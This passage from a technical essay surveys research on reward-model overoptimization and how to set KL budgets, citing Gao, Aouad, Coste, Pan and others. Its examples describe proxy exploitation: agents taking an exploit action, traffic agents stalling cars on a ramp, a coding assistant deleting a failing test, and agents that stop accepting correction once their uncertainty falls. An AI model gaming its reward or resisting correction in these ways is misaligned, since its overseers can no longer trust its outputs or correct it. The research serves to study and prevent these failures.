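| KL divergence at which the gain is gone | 4K* | about 7.4K* |

The last three rows follow from the first by calculus. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/2β, and squaring this gives K*. The gold score peaks at this distance, though one of Gao and colleagues' plots labels α/2β as the maximum score itself. For RL, the slope is α − β − β · log d, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1).

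With α = 0.6 and β = 0.12, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 0.75 when the KL budget is 6.25 nats, and falls back to the initial policy's level at 25 nats. If a better proxy halves β and leaves α unchanged, the best budget quadruples to 25 nats and the peak score doubles to 1.5. The best budget can grow even more under RL. With α = 1, lowering β from 1/2 to 1/3 raises it from 7.4 to 55 nats.

The curves also show how much gain is lost when the KL budget is too small or too large. With best-of-n, half the ideal budget gives 91% of the maximum gain, while twice the ideal budget gives 83%. For RL, the figures are 95% and 92%. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies therefore loses less by stopping early than by stopping late.

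Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They picked the RL curve after trying several others, and it can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory curve for the proxy scores.

### Larger proxies and more data

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters, the coefficients changed smoothly as the proxies grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of proxy size. For RL, α hardly changed and β fell, so the best budget increased. The distrust rationale predicts this, because only the proxy had improved. Gao and colleagues interpret the lower β as a sign that larger reward models are more robust on replies unlike their training data. They link α to the ordinary noise that shrinkage corrects for.

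More training data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, although the coefficients changed less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data did not help. A model that saw 2,000 comparisons four times reached a validation loss of 0.684, close to the 0.693 that corresponds to guessing, while one that saw 8,000 different comparisons once reached 0.655. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this.

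Their formula also suggests a benefit from replacing the proxy during training. Suppose a developer divides the total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh labels at each stage. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

k · (d/k) · (α − β · log(d/k)) = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

The peak of this curve is k times as far away as before, so the best total budget is k² times as large, and the peak gold score is k times as high. Gao and colleagues did not test this and expect it to fail once the stages become too short. The gain here comes from the fresh labels. In the earlier example of a moving reference policy, the proxy was never corrected between stages, and the agent ended up taking the exploit almost every time.

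### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues then held the proxy fixed and compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although one might expect the larger policy to exploit the proxy's flaws sooner. The gap between the proxy and gold scores, which indicates how much a policy has exploited the proxy, was also almost the same for both. The results were similar with proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters.

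So the best budget changed with the proxy but not when the policy grew fivefold. This supports the distrust rationale as a guide to when optimization starts to do harm. However, the experiment compared only two policy sizes, and Gao and colleagues say a closer study might reveal trends they missed. The result also can't show that information costs are unimportant, because the gold score doesn't subtract anything for the computation used in training. Gao and colleagues draw on the Bayesian reading of Korbak and colleagues to offer one possible explanation for why policy size didn't change the budget. A larger policy may be a better model of the human demonstrations it learned from, which improves the prior but leaves the evidence in the reward unchanged.

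All these RL runs omitted the usual explicit KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its weight, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. It also made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done. On this evidence, the penalty weight λ matters because it determines how far the policy moves, and a developer could get the same gold score by stopping training at the right KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings. Their RL algorithm, PPO, also limits how far the policy moves from its own recent version at each update, so even the runs without an explicit penalty were somewhat constrained.

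### How many nats a comparison buys

Gao and colleagues left open how the budget should depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a formula. In its model, the true utilities of all responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the responses is suitable, and the reference policy chooses among these independently of their utility. The agent learns the results of M pairwise comparisons of responses and may move at most K nats from the reference policy.

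Two limits apply to how much the agent can gain over the reference policy. The first comes from the KL budget. The best KL-regularized value is λ · log E_p0[exp(U/λ)], which for normally distributed utility is σ²/(2λ) above the average. No policy within the budget can therefore gain more than

λK + σ²/(2λ)

for any positive λ. This expression is smallest at λ = σ/√(2K), where it equals σ√(2K). The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The agent knows nothing about the others, so it can do no better than to pick the best of those 2pM, and the highest of that many normal draws is only about σ√(2 · log(2pM)) above average. Combining the two limits gives

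gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues also construct an agent whose gain is within a factor of √2 of this upper bound when K and M are large. They choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which takes about M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The agent samples about e^K of the suitable ones and picks the highest-ranked. The same scaling holds if the labels are noisy, with a constant that depends on the noise.

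They conclude that the budget K should grow like log(pM). A budget that grows more slowly wastes data, and one that grows faster, they say, risks overoptimization. Collecting ten times as much data would then justify 2.3 more nats. The rule does not give the budget's level. If every response suited every prompt (p = 1), the upper bound would stop rising at 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. The constructed agent would stop at about half those values, and a smaller p would lower all of them by an unknown amount.

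The theory doesn't show that a larger budget does harm, however. The proxy in Aouad and colleagues' construction is the posterior mean, the expected true utility of each response given all the comparisons. For any policy that relies on those comparisons, the average proxy score equals the average true utility. A larger budget never lowers the average proxy score, so it can't lower the average true utility either. The gain levels off at large K instead of falling because the scores are already shrunk to correct for error. In the model, more nats therefore stop helping at log(pM). The claim that they start to hurt there depends on real reward models being worse than a posterior mean, which they are, but the theory doesn't describe how.

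### The height of the peak and its location

Aouad and colleagues tested their formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They collected 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, increasing M by adding prompts. To find the best-of-n setting with the highest gold score, they used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They repeated the test with softmax weights instead of best-of-n, and with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones.

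For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. The benefit of extra data clearly grows very slowly. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not separate the two. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, while the two larger proxies favored the square root when the labels were noiseless. The two curves are hard to tell apart because each fit has its own slope and intercept, and √(log M) is nearly linear in log M for M between 600 and 300,000.

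The advice about K concerns the location of the peak, but these fits describe its height. The appendix plots gold and proxy scores against n for four amounts of data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, but Aouad and colleagues do not tabulate the peak's location or fit a curve to it. They also could not have seen a peak beyond 8 nats, the limit reached with their maximum of 8,192 samples.

The peak's height is indirect evidence about its location. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, the peak gold score equals (α/2) · √K*. If α did not depend on the amount of data, a peak height proportional to √(log M) would mean that K* is proportional to log M, as Aouad and colleagues recommend. But nobody has shown that α stays fixed, and when Gao and colleagues plotted both coefficients against the amount of data, they found a less clean pattern than for proxy size. The recommendation is plausible,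 but testing it directly would require measuring K* for many values of M.

### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO has the same problem, even though it trains directly on preference pairs and has no separate proxy to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven different weights on the KL penalty. They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

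For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With looser limits on KL, the models did best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the training data, and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' RL curve fit the win rates well, with half the error of a parabola in KL. But their best-of-n curve, a parabola in the square root of KL, fit about as well, so these data give no reason to prefer either of Gao's curves.

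The smallest model overoptimized almost at once, and the largest did so much less. With IPO, the largest model overoptimized little or not at all. In DPO, the policy also acts as its own reward model, because the method infers a reply's reward from the change in its log-probability from the reference policy. A larger model is therefore both a more capable agent and a better proxy. The experiment cannot separate the two, so its results need not contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size doesn't matter. Rafailov and colleagues' analysis of length suggests proxy quality is at least part of the explanation. The smaller models' rewards depended much more on the length of the reply, a simple feature weak models tend to over-rely on.

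These methods also have a weakness that a better reward model would not remove. Suppose there are three possible replies and the data compare only the first two, with one win each. If the reference policy gives those two equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest when the trained model does too. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 meet this condition, and so do 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. The data do not constrain the third reply, so the model may end up choosing it nearly always. Rafailov and colleagues trained small networks on a toy version of this problem and found that all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

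### Which kind of quality counts

If the best KL budget follows the quality of the proxy, the developer needs a way to measure that quality. Rafailov and colleagues found that the obvious measure, accuracy on held-out comparisons, had almost no relation to the final win rate among models of the same size. Gao and colleagues' suggestion about validation loss is based on the same measure.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that the order can even reverse. They trained creative-writing models using language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Some judges gave a verdict immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on pairs of Reddit stories ranked by votes, supplied the labels and rated the finished models.

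The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with judges that answered immediately reached higher gold ratings. With a 4-billion-parameter judge and a 4-billion-parameter policy, the policy trained with the reasoning judge rose to a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by the end of the comparison. The policy trained with the immediate-answer judge peaked at 961. Some partly trained reasoning judges also produced better policies than later, more accurate versions.

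Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. The ranking depends on one gold judge, and a small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The result still fits the running example. Held-out accuracy measures the proxy on ordinary outputs, where the example's proxy is nearly perfect, but the best budget depends on the proxy's errors on outputs that become common only under optimization. Raychev and colleagues found that larger judges generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy it was training.

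### Asking several reward models

One way to find errors on unusual outputs is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five on the same data, varying the random starting values and the order of examples. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

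Suppose in the running example all five models give B a score of 1, while four give C a score of 3 and the fifth gives it −1. The average score for C is 2.2, so an agent that maximizes the average still takes the exploit. An agent that maximizes the lowest score rejects C, because −1 is below B's score of 1. Subtracting half the variance of 2.56 from C's average leaves 0.92, so an agent that maximizes this penalized score also rejects C, but only narrowly. If all five models shared the same flaw, all three rules would choose C.

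Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons in some runs. With best-of-n sampling, neither the lowest-score rule nor the variance penalty overoptimized up to 12,500 samples, or about 8.4 nats. The plain average did overoptimize when the labels were noisy. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. This benefit added to the gain from using a larger reward model.

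With RL, the ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty. With noisy labels, a weight of 0.01 was enough and didn't noticeably lower the gold score. A single reward model required a weight of 0.2, which did lower it. So when the proxy improved and the policy stayed the same, the KL weight that prevented overoptimization fell to a twentieth. A reduction in computation can't explain the smaller weight, because scoring each reply with five reward models takes more computation than scoring it with one. This is some of the clearest evidence that in language-model training the right λ depends on how far one can trust the proxy.

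Ensembling can require only modest extra computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate reward models with a single model that has three output layers. Both reached similar gold scores, while an ordinary single reward model showed the usual rise and fall in gold score.

### Stopping at the peak

A developer who can't improve the proxy can still try to find the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) does this for methods that select among samples at inference time. It compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the output that wins a large best-of-n draw tends to be one the proxy overrates.

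A simple case shows how the best n depends on the proxy. Let u again be an output's rank by proxy score, from 0 to 1, and suppose that its true utility is u − u^k, where k is large. The subtracted term is close to zero except in roughly the top 1/k of outputs, so the proxy orders outputs correctly except near the very top. With n draws, the winner's rank has density n · u^(n−1), and average true utility is

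n/(n+1) − n/(n+k)

which is highest at n = √k.

| k | Best n | KL at the best n (nats) | True utility at the best n | True utility at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.6 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

When the flawed share of outputs becomes a hundred times smaller, the best budget grows by about 2.3 nats, so it grows with the logarithm of how rare errors are. If errors became rarer in proportion to the amount of preference data M, or to a power of M, the best budget would grow with log M, as Aouad and colleagues recommend, but here exceeding that budget would cause a real loss.

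In practice nobody knows the formula for true utility, so Khalaf and colleagues estimate the peak from a sample. Their method, HedgeTune, requires a set of outputs with both proxy scores and true scores, which might come from a slow but better judge. It converts the proxy scores to ranks and solves for the n at which the slope of average true utility is zero. The developer does this once and then uses that n. The same approach can set the temperature for soft best-of-n, which draws n samples and chooses among them by softmax. It also works for Best-of-Poisson, which needs only one parameter because it draws a random number of samples. When scores are ranks, Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of the softmax rule at the same average score.

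HedgeTune relies on average true utility having a single peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for best-of-n and similar methods, average true utility changes direction at most once, for any bounded true utility. That is too general. Suppose that true utility is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 80th percentiles of the proxy, 1 for the top 0.1%, and 0 for everything else. The average is 0.30 for one sample, 0.39 for two, 0.03 for twenty and 0.63 for a thousand, so it rises, falls and rises again. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if true utility rises and then falls once as the proxy rank increases. This reasonably describes many flawed proxies, but a developer should check it before trusting the first peak.

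Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with up to 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts. Where overoptimization occurred, they found an n that reached the peak gold reward, and soft best-of-n with the right temperature did so without the later decline. In some runs the proxy conflicted with the gold reward from the start, and it was best to ignore the proxy and sample from the reference policy. In a simulation where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature produced about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

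If the sample of true scores contains no exploits, the tuned n will be too high, as with the estimated correlation in the running example. A developer who has true scores could also use them to retrain the proxy, which would raise the peak that tuning n only locates.

### Why a budget does not carry over between methods

The peaks in these experiments occur at very different KL divergences. Coste and colleagues' best-of-n runs ended at 8.4 nats, while their RL plots extend to 150. Gao and colleagues also found that RL needs far more KL than best-of-n to reach the peak and to overoptimize.

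A policy can move away from the reference without raising its proxy score. Best-of-n returns only outputs that the reference policy produced, so almost all of its KL divergence comes from favoring high scores. RL instead changes the policy a little at every step, and without a penalty its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of these changes may affect neither the proxy nor the gold score. For example, if a model starts ending every reply with a phrase that the reference policy used once in a thousand replies, the habit adds 6.9 nats. A drift of 0.02 nats per token adds 10 nats over a 500-token reply. Conversely, Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behavior while adding little KL divergence.

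For a single method, KL divergence still gives clean trends, and the two policy sizes peaked at nearly the same value. Gao and colleagues found that RL and best-of-n look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead of KL, though RL still starts with a larger gap between the two scores and ends with a higher peak. A developer who finds the best-of-n peak at 6 nats therefore has little reason to stop RL at 6 nats, and doing so would probably fall well short of the RL peak. The recommendation that K grow like log M has the same limit for now, because Aouad and colleagues tested their formula only by selecting or reweighting samples from a fixed reference policy and left policy training to later work.

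## What does each rationale recommend as capability grows?

Each peak in those experiments is specific to one proxy and one way of optimizing it, but developers keep building agents that can search further. Under the information-cost rationale, these agents should depart further from the reference policy, whereas under the distrust rationale they should do so only if the proxy has also improved.

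### A falling price

The information-cost argument has three premises: λ is the price of the computation needed to improve on the default by one nat, that price falls as hardware and algorithms improve, and nothing else keeps the agent from maximizing its score. If all three are true, λ approaches zero and the agent approaches a pure maximizer.

The experiments on people cast doubt on the first premise, because a fixed utility loss per nat fitted their behavior poorly. But the conclusion doesn't need the loss per nat to be fixed. Suppose the agent in the running example draws actions from p0, keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and loses a fixed amount of utility for each draw. It picks the number of draws that maximizes its average score minus the total loss.

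| Price per draw | Draws | KL (nats) | Share of the exploit C | Average proxy score minus price of draws | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24 | 1.9 | 2.4% | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 3.9 | 50% | 1.31 | −2.0 |
| 0.0001 | 2,995 | 6.5 | 95% | 2.60 | −4.7 |

Each tenfold fall in the price adds between 2 and 2.6 nats. This is close to best-of-n sampling, where taking ten times as many samples generally adds about 2.3 nats, the natural logarithm of 10. The agent's policy therefore sharpens slowly even if computing gets cheaper quickly.

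By its own accounting, the agent gains every time the cost per draw falls. Its true utility is good only in the first row, and only by coincidence. If draws had no cost, best-of-n would reach its highest average true utility, also 0.78, at 27 draws, and a cost of 0.01 happened to stop the agent at about that point. The third premise is the one that fails here. The exploit was always a reason to stop early, but when the cost per draw was high, the agent stopped early anyway.

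### Do harder problems keep an agent soft?

One reply is that people give faster computers harder problems, so an agent may always be short of computation. Blind search supports this. Suppose a good plan has 100 steps and departs from the default, p0, by one nat at each, or 100 nats in total. An agent that draws complete plans from p0 needs at least e^100 draws to find it, or about 3 × 10^43. A computer ten times as fast extends the search by only 2.3 nats.

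Search usually has more guidance than that, however. If the agent can score each step separately, drawing ten candidates per step and keeping the best gives a KL divergence of 1.4 nats per step, or 140 nats over the whole 100-step plan, with only 1,000 draws. Training also stores the results of earlier searches.

The reply also doesn't account for old problems, which don't get any harder. The agent that used 24 draws to choose among A, B and C will use 693 on the same choice when the information-processing cost λ falls. Higher stakes also increase the number of draws, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as cutting λ to a tenth.

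Even if problems did get harder as fast as computers got faster, the resulting softness would be a poor safeguard. Difficulty determines which actions the agent fails to find, and these may well be the good ones. A programmer's assistant that can't fix a hard bug may still find it easy to delete the test that reveals the bug. Harder problems are also often ones on which nobody has checked the proxy, so the distrust rationale would support a higher λ for them, while the information-cost rationale would support at most the same λ.

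### What the proxy is known to get right

On the distrust rationale, the budget depends on where the proxy starts to go wrong. In the running example, the best number of free draws is 27, even on a computer a million times as fast, and it would change only if the scores or p0 changed. This fits the finding that a policy five times as large peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the proposal that the budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of preference data.

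Under that proposal, ten times as much data justifies 2.3 more nats of KL divergence, which is also what ten times as much computation adds under best-of-n. Suppose computation grows a thousandfold and preference data tenfold. The agent can then move 6.9 nats further, but the proposal justifies only 2.3. If the agent started at its ideal budget and used all its new computation, it would overshoot by 4.6 nats.

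A distrust setting doesn't have to involve KL. In the regret method of Wang and colleagues, the designer sets δ, the total error the proxy might contain. As δ shrinks, the agent's policy approaches plain maximization of the proxy. In the running example, the agent always takes C when δ is at most 2, the gap between the scores of C and B, and starts to mix in B when δ is larger. The formula has no term for computing power, so a faster computer gives no reason to change δ.

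### More computation at a fixed temperature

An agent that distrusts its proxy can still make use of extra computation. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, compare two ways of spending it when a language model answers a question. One is best-of-n. Faria and Smith show that if the scores of the model's replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the output of best-of-n roughly matches a KL-regularized policy with

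λ = σ / ( √(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π) / (2√(2 log n)) )

This gives a λ of 0.42σ for 100 samples, 0.32σ for 1,000 and 0.21σ for a million. Increasing n therefore lowers λ, even for someone who doesn't mean to trust the proxy more.

Their own method, QAlign, keeps λ fixed and uses the computation to sample from that one KL-regularized policy more accurately. It starts with a reply from the model, picks a random position in it, and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It then accepts the new version with probability

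min( 1, exp((new score − old score)/λ) · old length/new length )

and repeats. At λ = 1, for example, it accepts a version of the same length that scores 0.5 lower 61% of the time. The replies it visits come to follow the KL-regularized policy, whatever the first reply was. QAlign finally returns the most common answer among them, or for open-ended tasks the reply most similar to the others.

Faria and Smith first tested a reward model they had trained for mathematics on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school problems. With up to 4,096 samples per problem, best-of-n improved and briefly beat QAlign, but then made more errors as computation increased, while QAlign's error rate kept falling. With a general-purpose reward model, best-of-n began to get worse after less computation. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks at 1,024 samples, using the same model throughout.

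| Method | Uses the reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Yes, takes the top score | 53.5% |
| Majority vote | No | 62.3% |
| Majority vote weighted by exp(score/λ) | Yes | 59.2% |
| QAlign | Yes | 67.1% |

Best-of-n did worse than a vote that ignored the reward model, as one would expect from heavy optimization of an unreliable proxy. It is unclear how much of QAlign's lead comes from the fixed λ, because QAlign also votes and best-of-n doesn't. Faria and Smith chose the λ at which the method accepted about half of its rewritten replies on 128 practice questions, so that it would move efficiently among replies. They did not base λ on how reliable the reward model was. The experiment shows that developers can separate the amount of computation from the distance traveled, but not how they should choose the distance.

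### Stronger agents with the same proxy

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens when agents become more capable but their proxy reward doesn't improve. They built nine flawed proxies in four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. The agents had no trusted base policy to stay near. As they increased the number of model parameters by two to four orders of magnitude, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it fell suddenly when the model passed a certain size.

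In one traffic task, the agent controls some of the cars that join a highway. People want short trips, but the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Small models merge their cars and slow the others a little. Larger models stop their cars on the ramp, so the more numerous cars on the highway never have to brake. This raises the average speed but leaves the passengers on the ramp stuck. The change in behavior is abrupt, so a designer who had plotted true reward against model size for only the smaller models would have had little warning.

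Increases in capabilities other than model size also lowered true reward. In a Riverraid task whose proxy put too little weight on smooth movement, true reward rose with training and then fell. When the traffic agent could control acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed about the same but true reward fell. More virus testing gave the pandemic agent better information but slightly lowered true reward.

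With four of the nine proxies, larger models did no harm. In one case, the proxy rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger models flew better, survived longer and scored more, because the game also gives points for passing checkpoints. Greater capability was harmful with some proxies and useful with others, so a rule based on capability alone would have been wrong about half the time. But Pan and colleagues used small networks and designed the proxies to be flawed, so the split is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail.

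"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" also tested a trusted policy as a warning system. The trusted policy was a small or medium model with acceptable behavior, and detectors measured how far other models' action choices were from it, using two symmetric relatives of KL divergence. A random detector ranks a bad policy above an acceptable one 50% of the time. Average divergence from the trusted policy ranked them correctly 89% of the time in one traffic task but only 45% in the pandemic task. Every detector tested came close to guessing on at least one task. A model can therefore stay fairly close to a trusted policy at each step and still cause the harm that the designer wants to detect.

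### How much a designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyzes the limit in which an agent knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed proxy for the value of outcomes. It compares this agent with two baselines. The first is the best policy someone could choose knowing nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot run by an untrained network, for example, would fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. The second is a perfectly informed agent that maximizes a score unrelated to the designer's wishes, which may lead it to rearrange the world in pursuit of something arbitrary. The paper defines a result as catastrophic if its value is below a threshold v, set between the values of the two baselines.

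Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the information about the designer's wishes that the proxy must contain if the agent is to reach v:

information ≥ (1/a) · KL( coin with chance v ‖ coin with chance u )

Here u is close to the value the agent would reach with the unrelated score. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The *attainability* a is the highest of these chances. If v is 0.5 and u is 0.01, the KL term is 2.3 bits, and if a is at most one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

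The reason for dividing by a is that any single good outcome the designer describes will probably turn out to be impossible. So the proxy has to rank a long list of good outcomes, so that one is available whatever the environment is like. For a coding agent whose outcomes are long records of a company's future software use, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

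The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning how bad one blackout is reveals nothing about the next. Human preferences don't meet this assumption, and reward models are useful only because they generalize. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes, with the same value throughout a group and independent values between groups. They argue that the list stays long if similar outcomes are about equally attainable. Because the extension still assumes independence between groups, it explains how an excellent optimizer could turn an incomplete proxy into a disaster, but not how many bits a real proxy needs.

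Their other theorem supports a KL penalty. Let the reference policy be an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and suppose some of these are in fact better than others. Then for any limit on the information in the proxy, there is a proxy within the limit and a finite λ at which the KL-regularized agent does better than the reference policy. They call this "Goldilocks' Law" because too much optimization is catastrophic and too little is useless. The theorem doesn't show how to find that λ or how large the gain is.

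Marklund and colleagues intend the penalty to protect people from a flawed proxy, and on their account a designer should keep it even when computation is free. They describe it as a limit on the agent's capability, which sounds like the information-cost rationale.

### When distrust should grow

In that model, the reference policy is safe because it acts randomly, and sabotaging a power grid takes skill. A language model's reference policy is trained on a great deal of human writing and becomes more skilled with each generation. Some of that skill makes exploits more likely. For example, a base model that has learned how an automated judge works may find the judge's flaws without any training on its scores.

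In the running example, suppose the probability of C under p0 changes while the probability of B stays at 0.099 and A makes up the difference. The scores don't change.

| Probability of C under p0 | Share of C at λ = 1 | Average true utility at λ = 1 | λ with the highest true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| 0.001 | 1.7% | 0.14 | 1.18 |
| 0.01 | 14.8% | −0.54 | no limit |

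When C becomes ten times as common, its share at λ = 1 rises from 1.7% to about 15%. The penalty protects less because C is now 4.6 nats from the reference policy p0 instead of 6.9. The designer would have to raise λ to about 5.4 to bring C's share back to 1.7%. But any finite λ, including 5.4, now gives lower true utility than p0, because a higher proxy score indicates lower true utility on average, even among actions drawn from p0. The agent should therefore follow p0.

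The information-cost rationale, by contrast, recommends taking the highest-scoring action more often when the base model is more likely to propose it, because the base model has already done part of the search. A designer who upgrades the base model but keeps the old λ therefore implicitly trusts the proxy as much as before, even though the new model may be better at finding the proxy's flaws.

Distrust of the proxy should also grow when an agent moves to tasks the proxy's designers never tested, and when the agent's work becomes too difficult for the people or models that judge it.

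### When distrust should shrink

A designer has good reason to lower λ after fixing an exploit, collecting preference data on the outputs that training makes common, or finding a judge that makes fewer errors on those outputs. More computing power can also improve the proxy, because larger reward models are often more reliable. Both rationales may therefore predict that λ falls as developers use more computing power, so an experiment has to hold the proxy fixed to tell them apart.

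A small remaining error in the proxy can still do great damage under full optimization. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with a terminal goal and an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step toward the terminal one. Reaching the terminal goal earns a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Suppose that this takes 1,000 moments, and that the proxy mistakenly gives the agent M/20 for every moment it stays at the instrumental goal. An agent that keeps returning to the terminal goal averages about M/1,000 per moment, whereas one that stays at the instrumental goal averages M/20, or 50 times as much. The agent that maximizes the proxy therefore never reaches the goal the designer cares about, and reducing the error to M/100 would not change its behavior.

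Distrust can also shrink for a bad reason. Suppose an agent accepts corrections because it is unsure what people want. Each correction reduces its uncertainty, and once it expects to learn nothing more, it no longer has that reason to accept another. AI safety researchers call this "fully updated deference". The agent's confidence depends on its assumptions about how feedback relates to what people want, and these may be wrong. If raters tend to prefer long answers because they look thorough, and the agent assumes raters' errors are random, 10,000 comparisons will leave it almost certain that people want long answers.

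A penalty that depends on the agent's own remaining uncertainty would therefore fade as data accumulates, even if the proxy's error remains. It is safer to lower λ based on evidence from outside the proxy, such as how often independent checks find that the proxy overrated heavily optimized outputs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer keep updating the proxy while the agent works. The designer could comment on the agent's behavior, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn people's preferences from what it observes. Marklund and colleagues leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

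### Two prices on one divergence

An agent may have both reasons for a penalty. Suppose each nat of departure from p0 uses up λ₁ units of utility in computation, and the designer adds a penalty of λ₂ per nat because the proxy is unreliable. If both use the same reference policy, the objective is

E_p[U] − λ₁ · KL(p‖p0) − λ₂ · KL(p‖p0) = E_p[U] − (λ₁ + λ₂) · KL(p‖p0)

and the agent follows the softmax rule with temperature λ₁ + λ₂. When computation gets cheaper, the temperature falls toward λ₂ and stops there. Distrust puts a floor under λ.

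The sum is exact if the harm from proxy errors grows by λ₂ with each nat, and it is nearly exact in the running example. When computation uses no utility, the best temperature is 1.18. If computation uses one unit of utility per nat, the softmax policy with the highest true utility after subtracting what computation uses has a temperature of 2.19, almost the same as 1 + 1.18. If computation uses 0.1 units per nat, the best temperature is 1.26, and the sum is 1.28.

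If the designer sets a KL budget instead of a second price, the agent's temperature is the higher of the price of computing and the temperature at which the budget binds. With a budget of 0.066 nats, the amount the agent uses at a temperature of 1.18, an agent with a computing price of 2 stays under budget. Once the price falls below 1.18, the budget binds and the temperature stays at 1.18.

The two penalties may also have different reference policies, since a default that saves computation can adapt to the agent's habits while a trusted policy has to stay fixed. Call the habit q. With λ = λ₁ + λ₂, the best policy is proportional to

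q(a)^(λ₁/λ) · p0(a)^(λ₂/λ) · exp(U(a)/λ)

The exponents on the habit and the trusted policy are proportional to the coefficients on their respective penalties. As computation becomes easier, the habit's coefficient shrinks, so the habit drops out and the trusted policy remains. If the agent faces only one situation and its habit adapts fully, the penalty for departing from the habit is zero whatever its coefficient, and only the penalty for departing from the trusted policy stops the agent from always taking C.

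### A planner with two settings

Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, built a planner that keeps the two concerns apart. One penalty is the usual λ · KL for departing from a reference policy, which they interpret as limited computation. The other concerns the planner's beliefs about how the world responds to its actions. A pessimistic planner may shift its beliefs toward worse possibilities, at a price of κ per nat of departure from what its evidence supports. If an action's value depends on an unknown fact and is v under a given possibility, the planner treats it as worth

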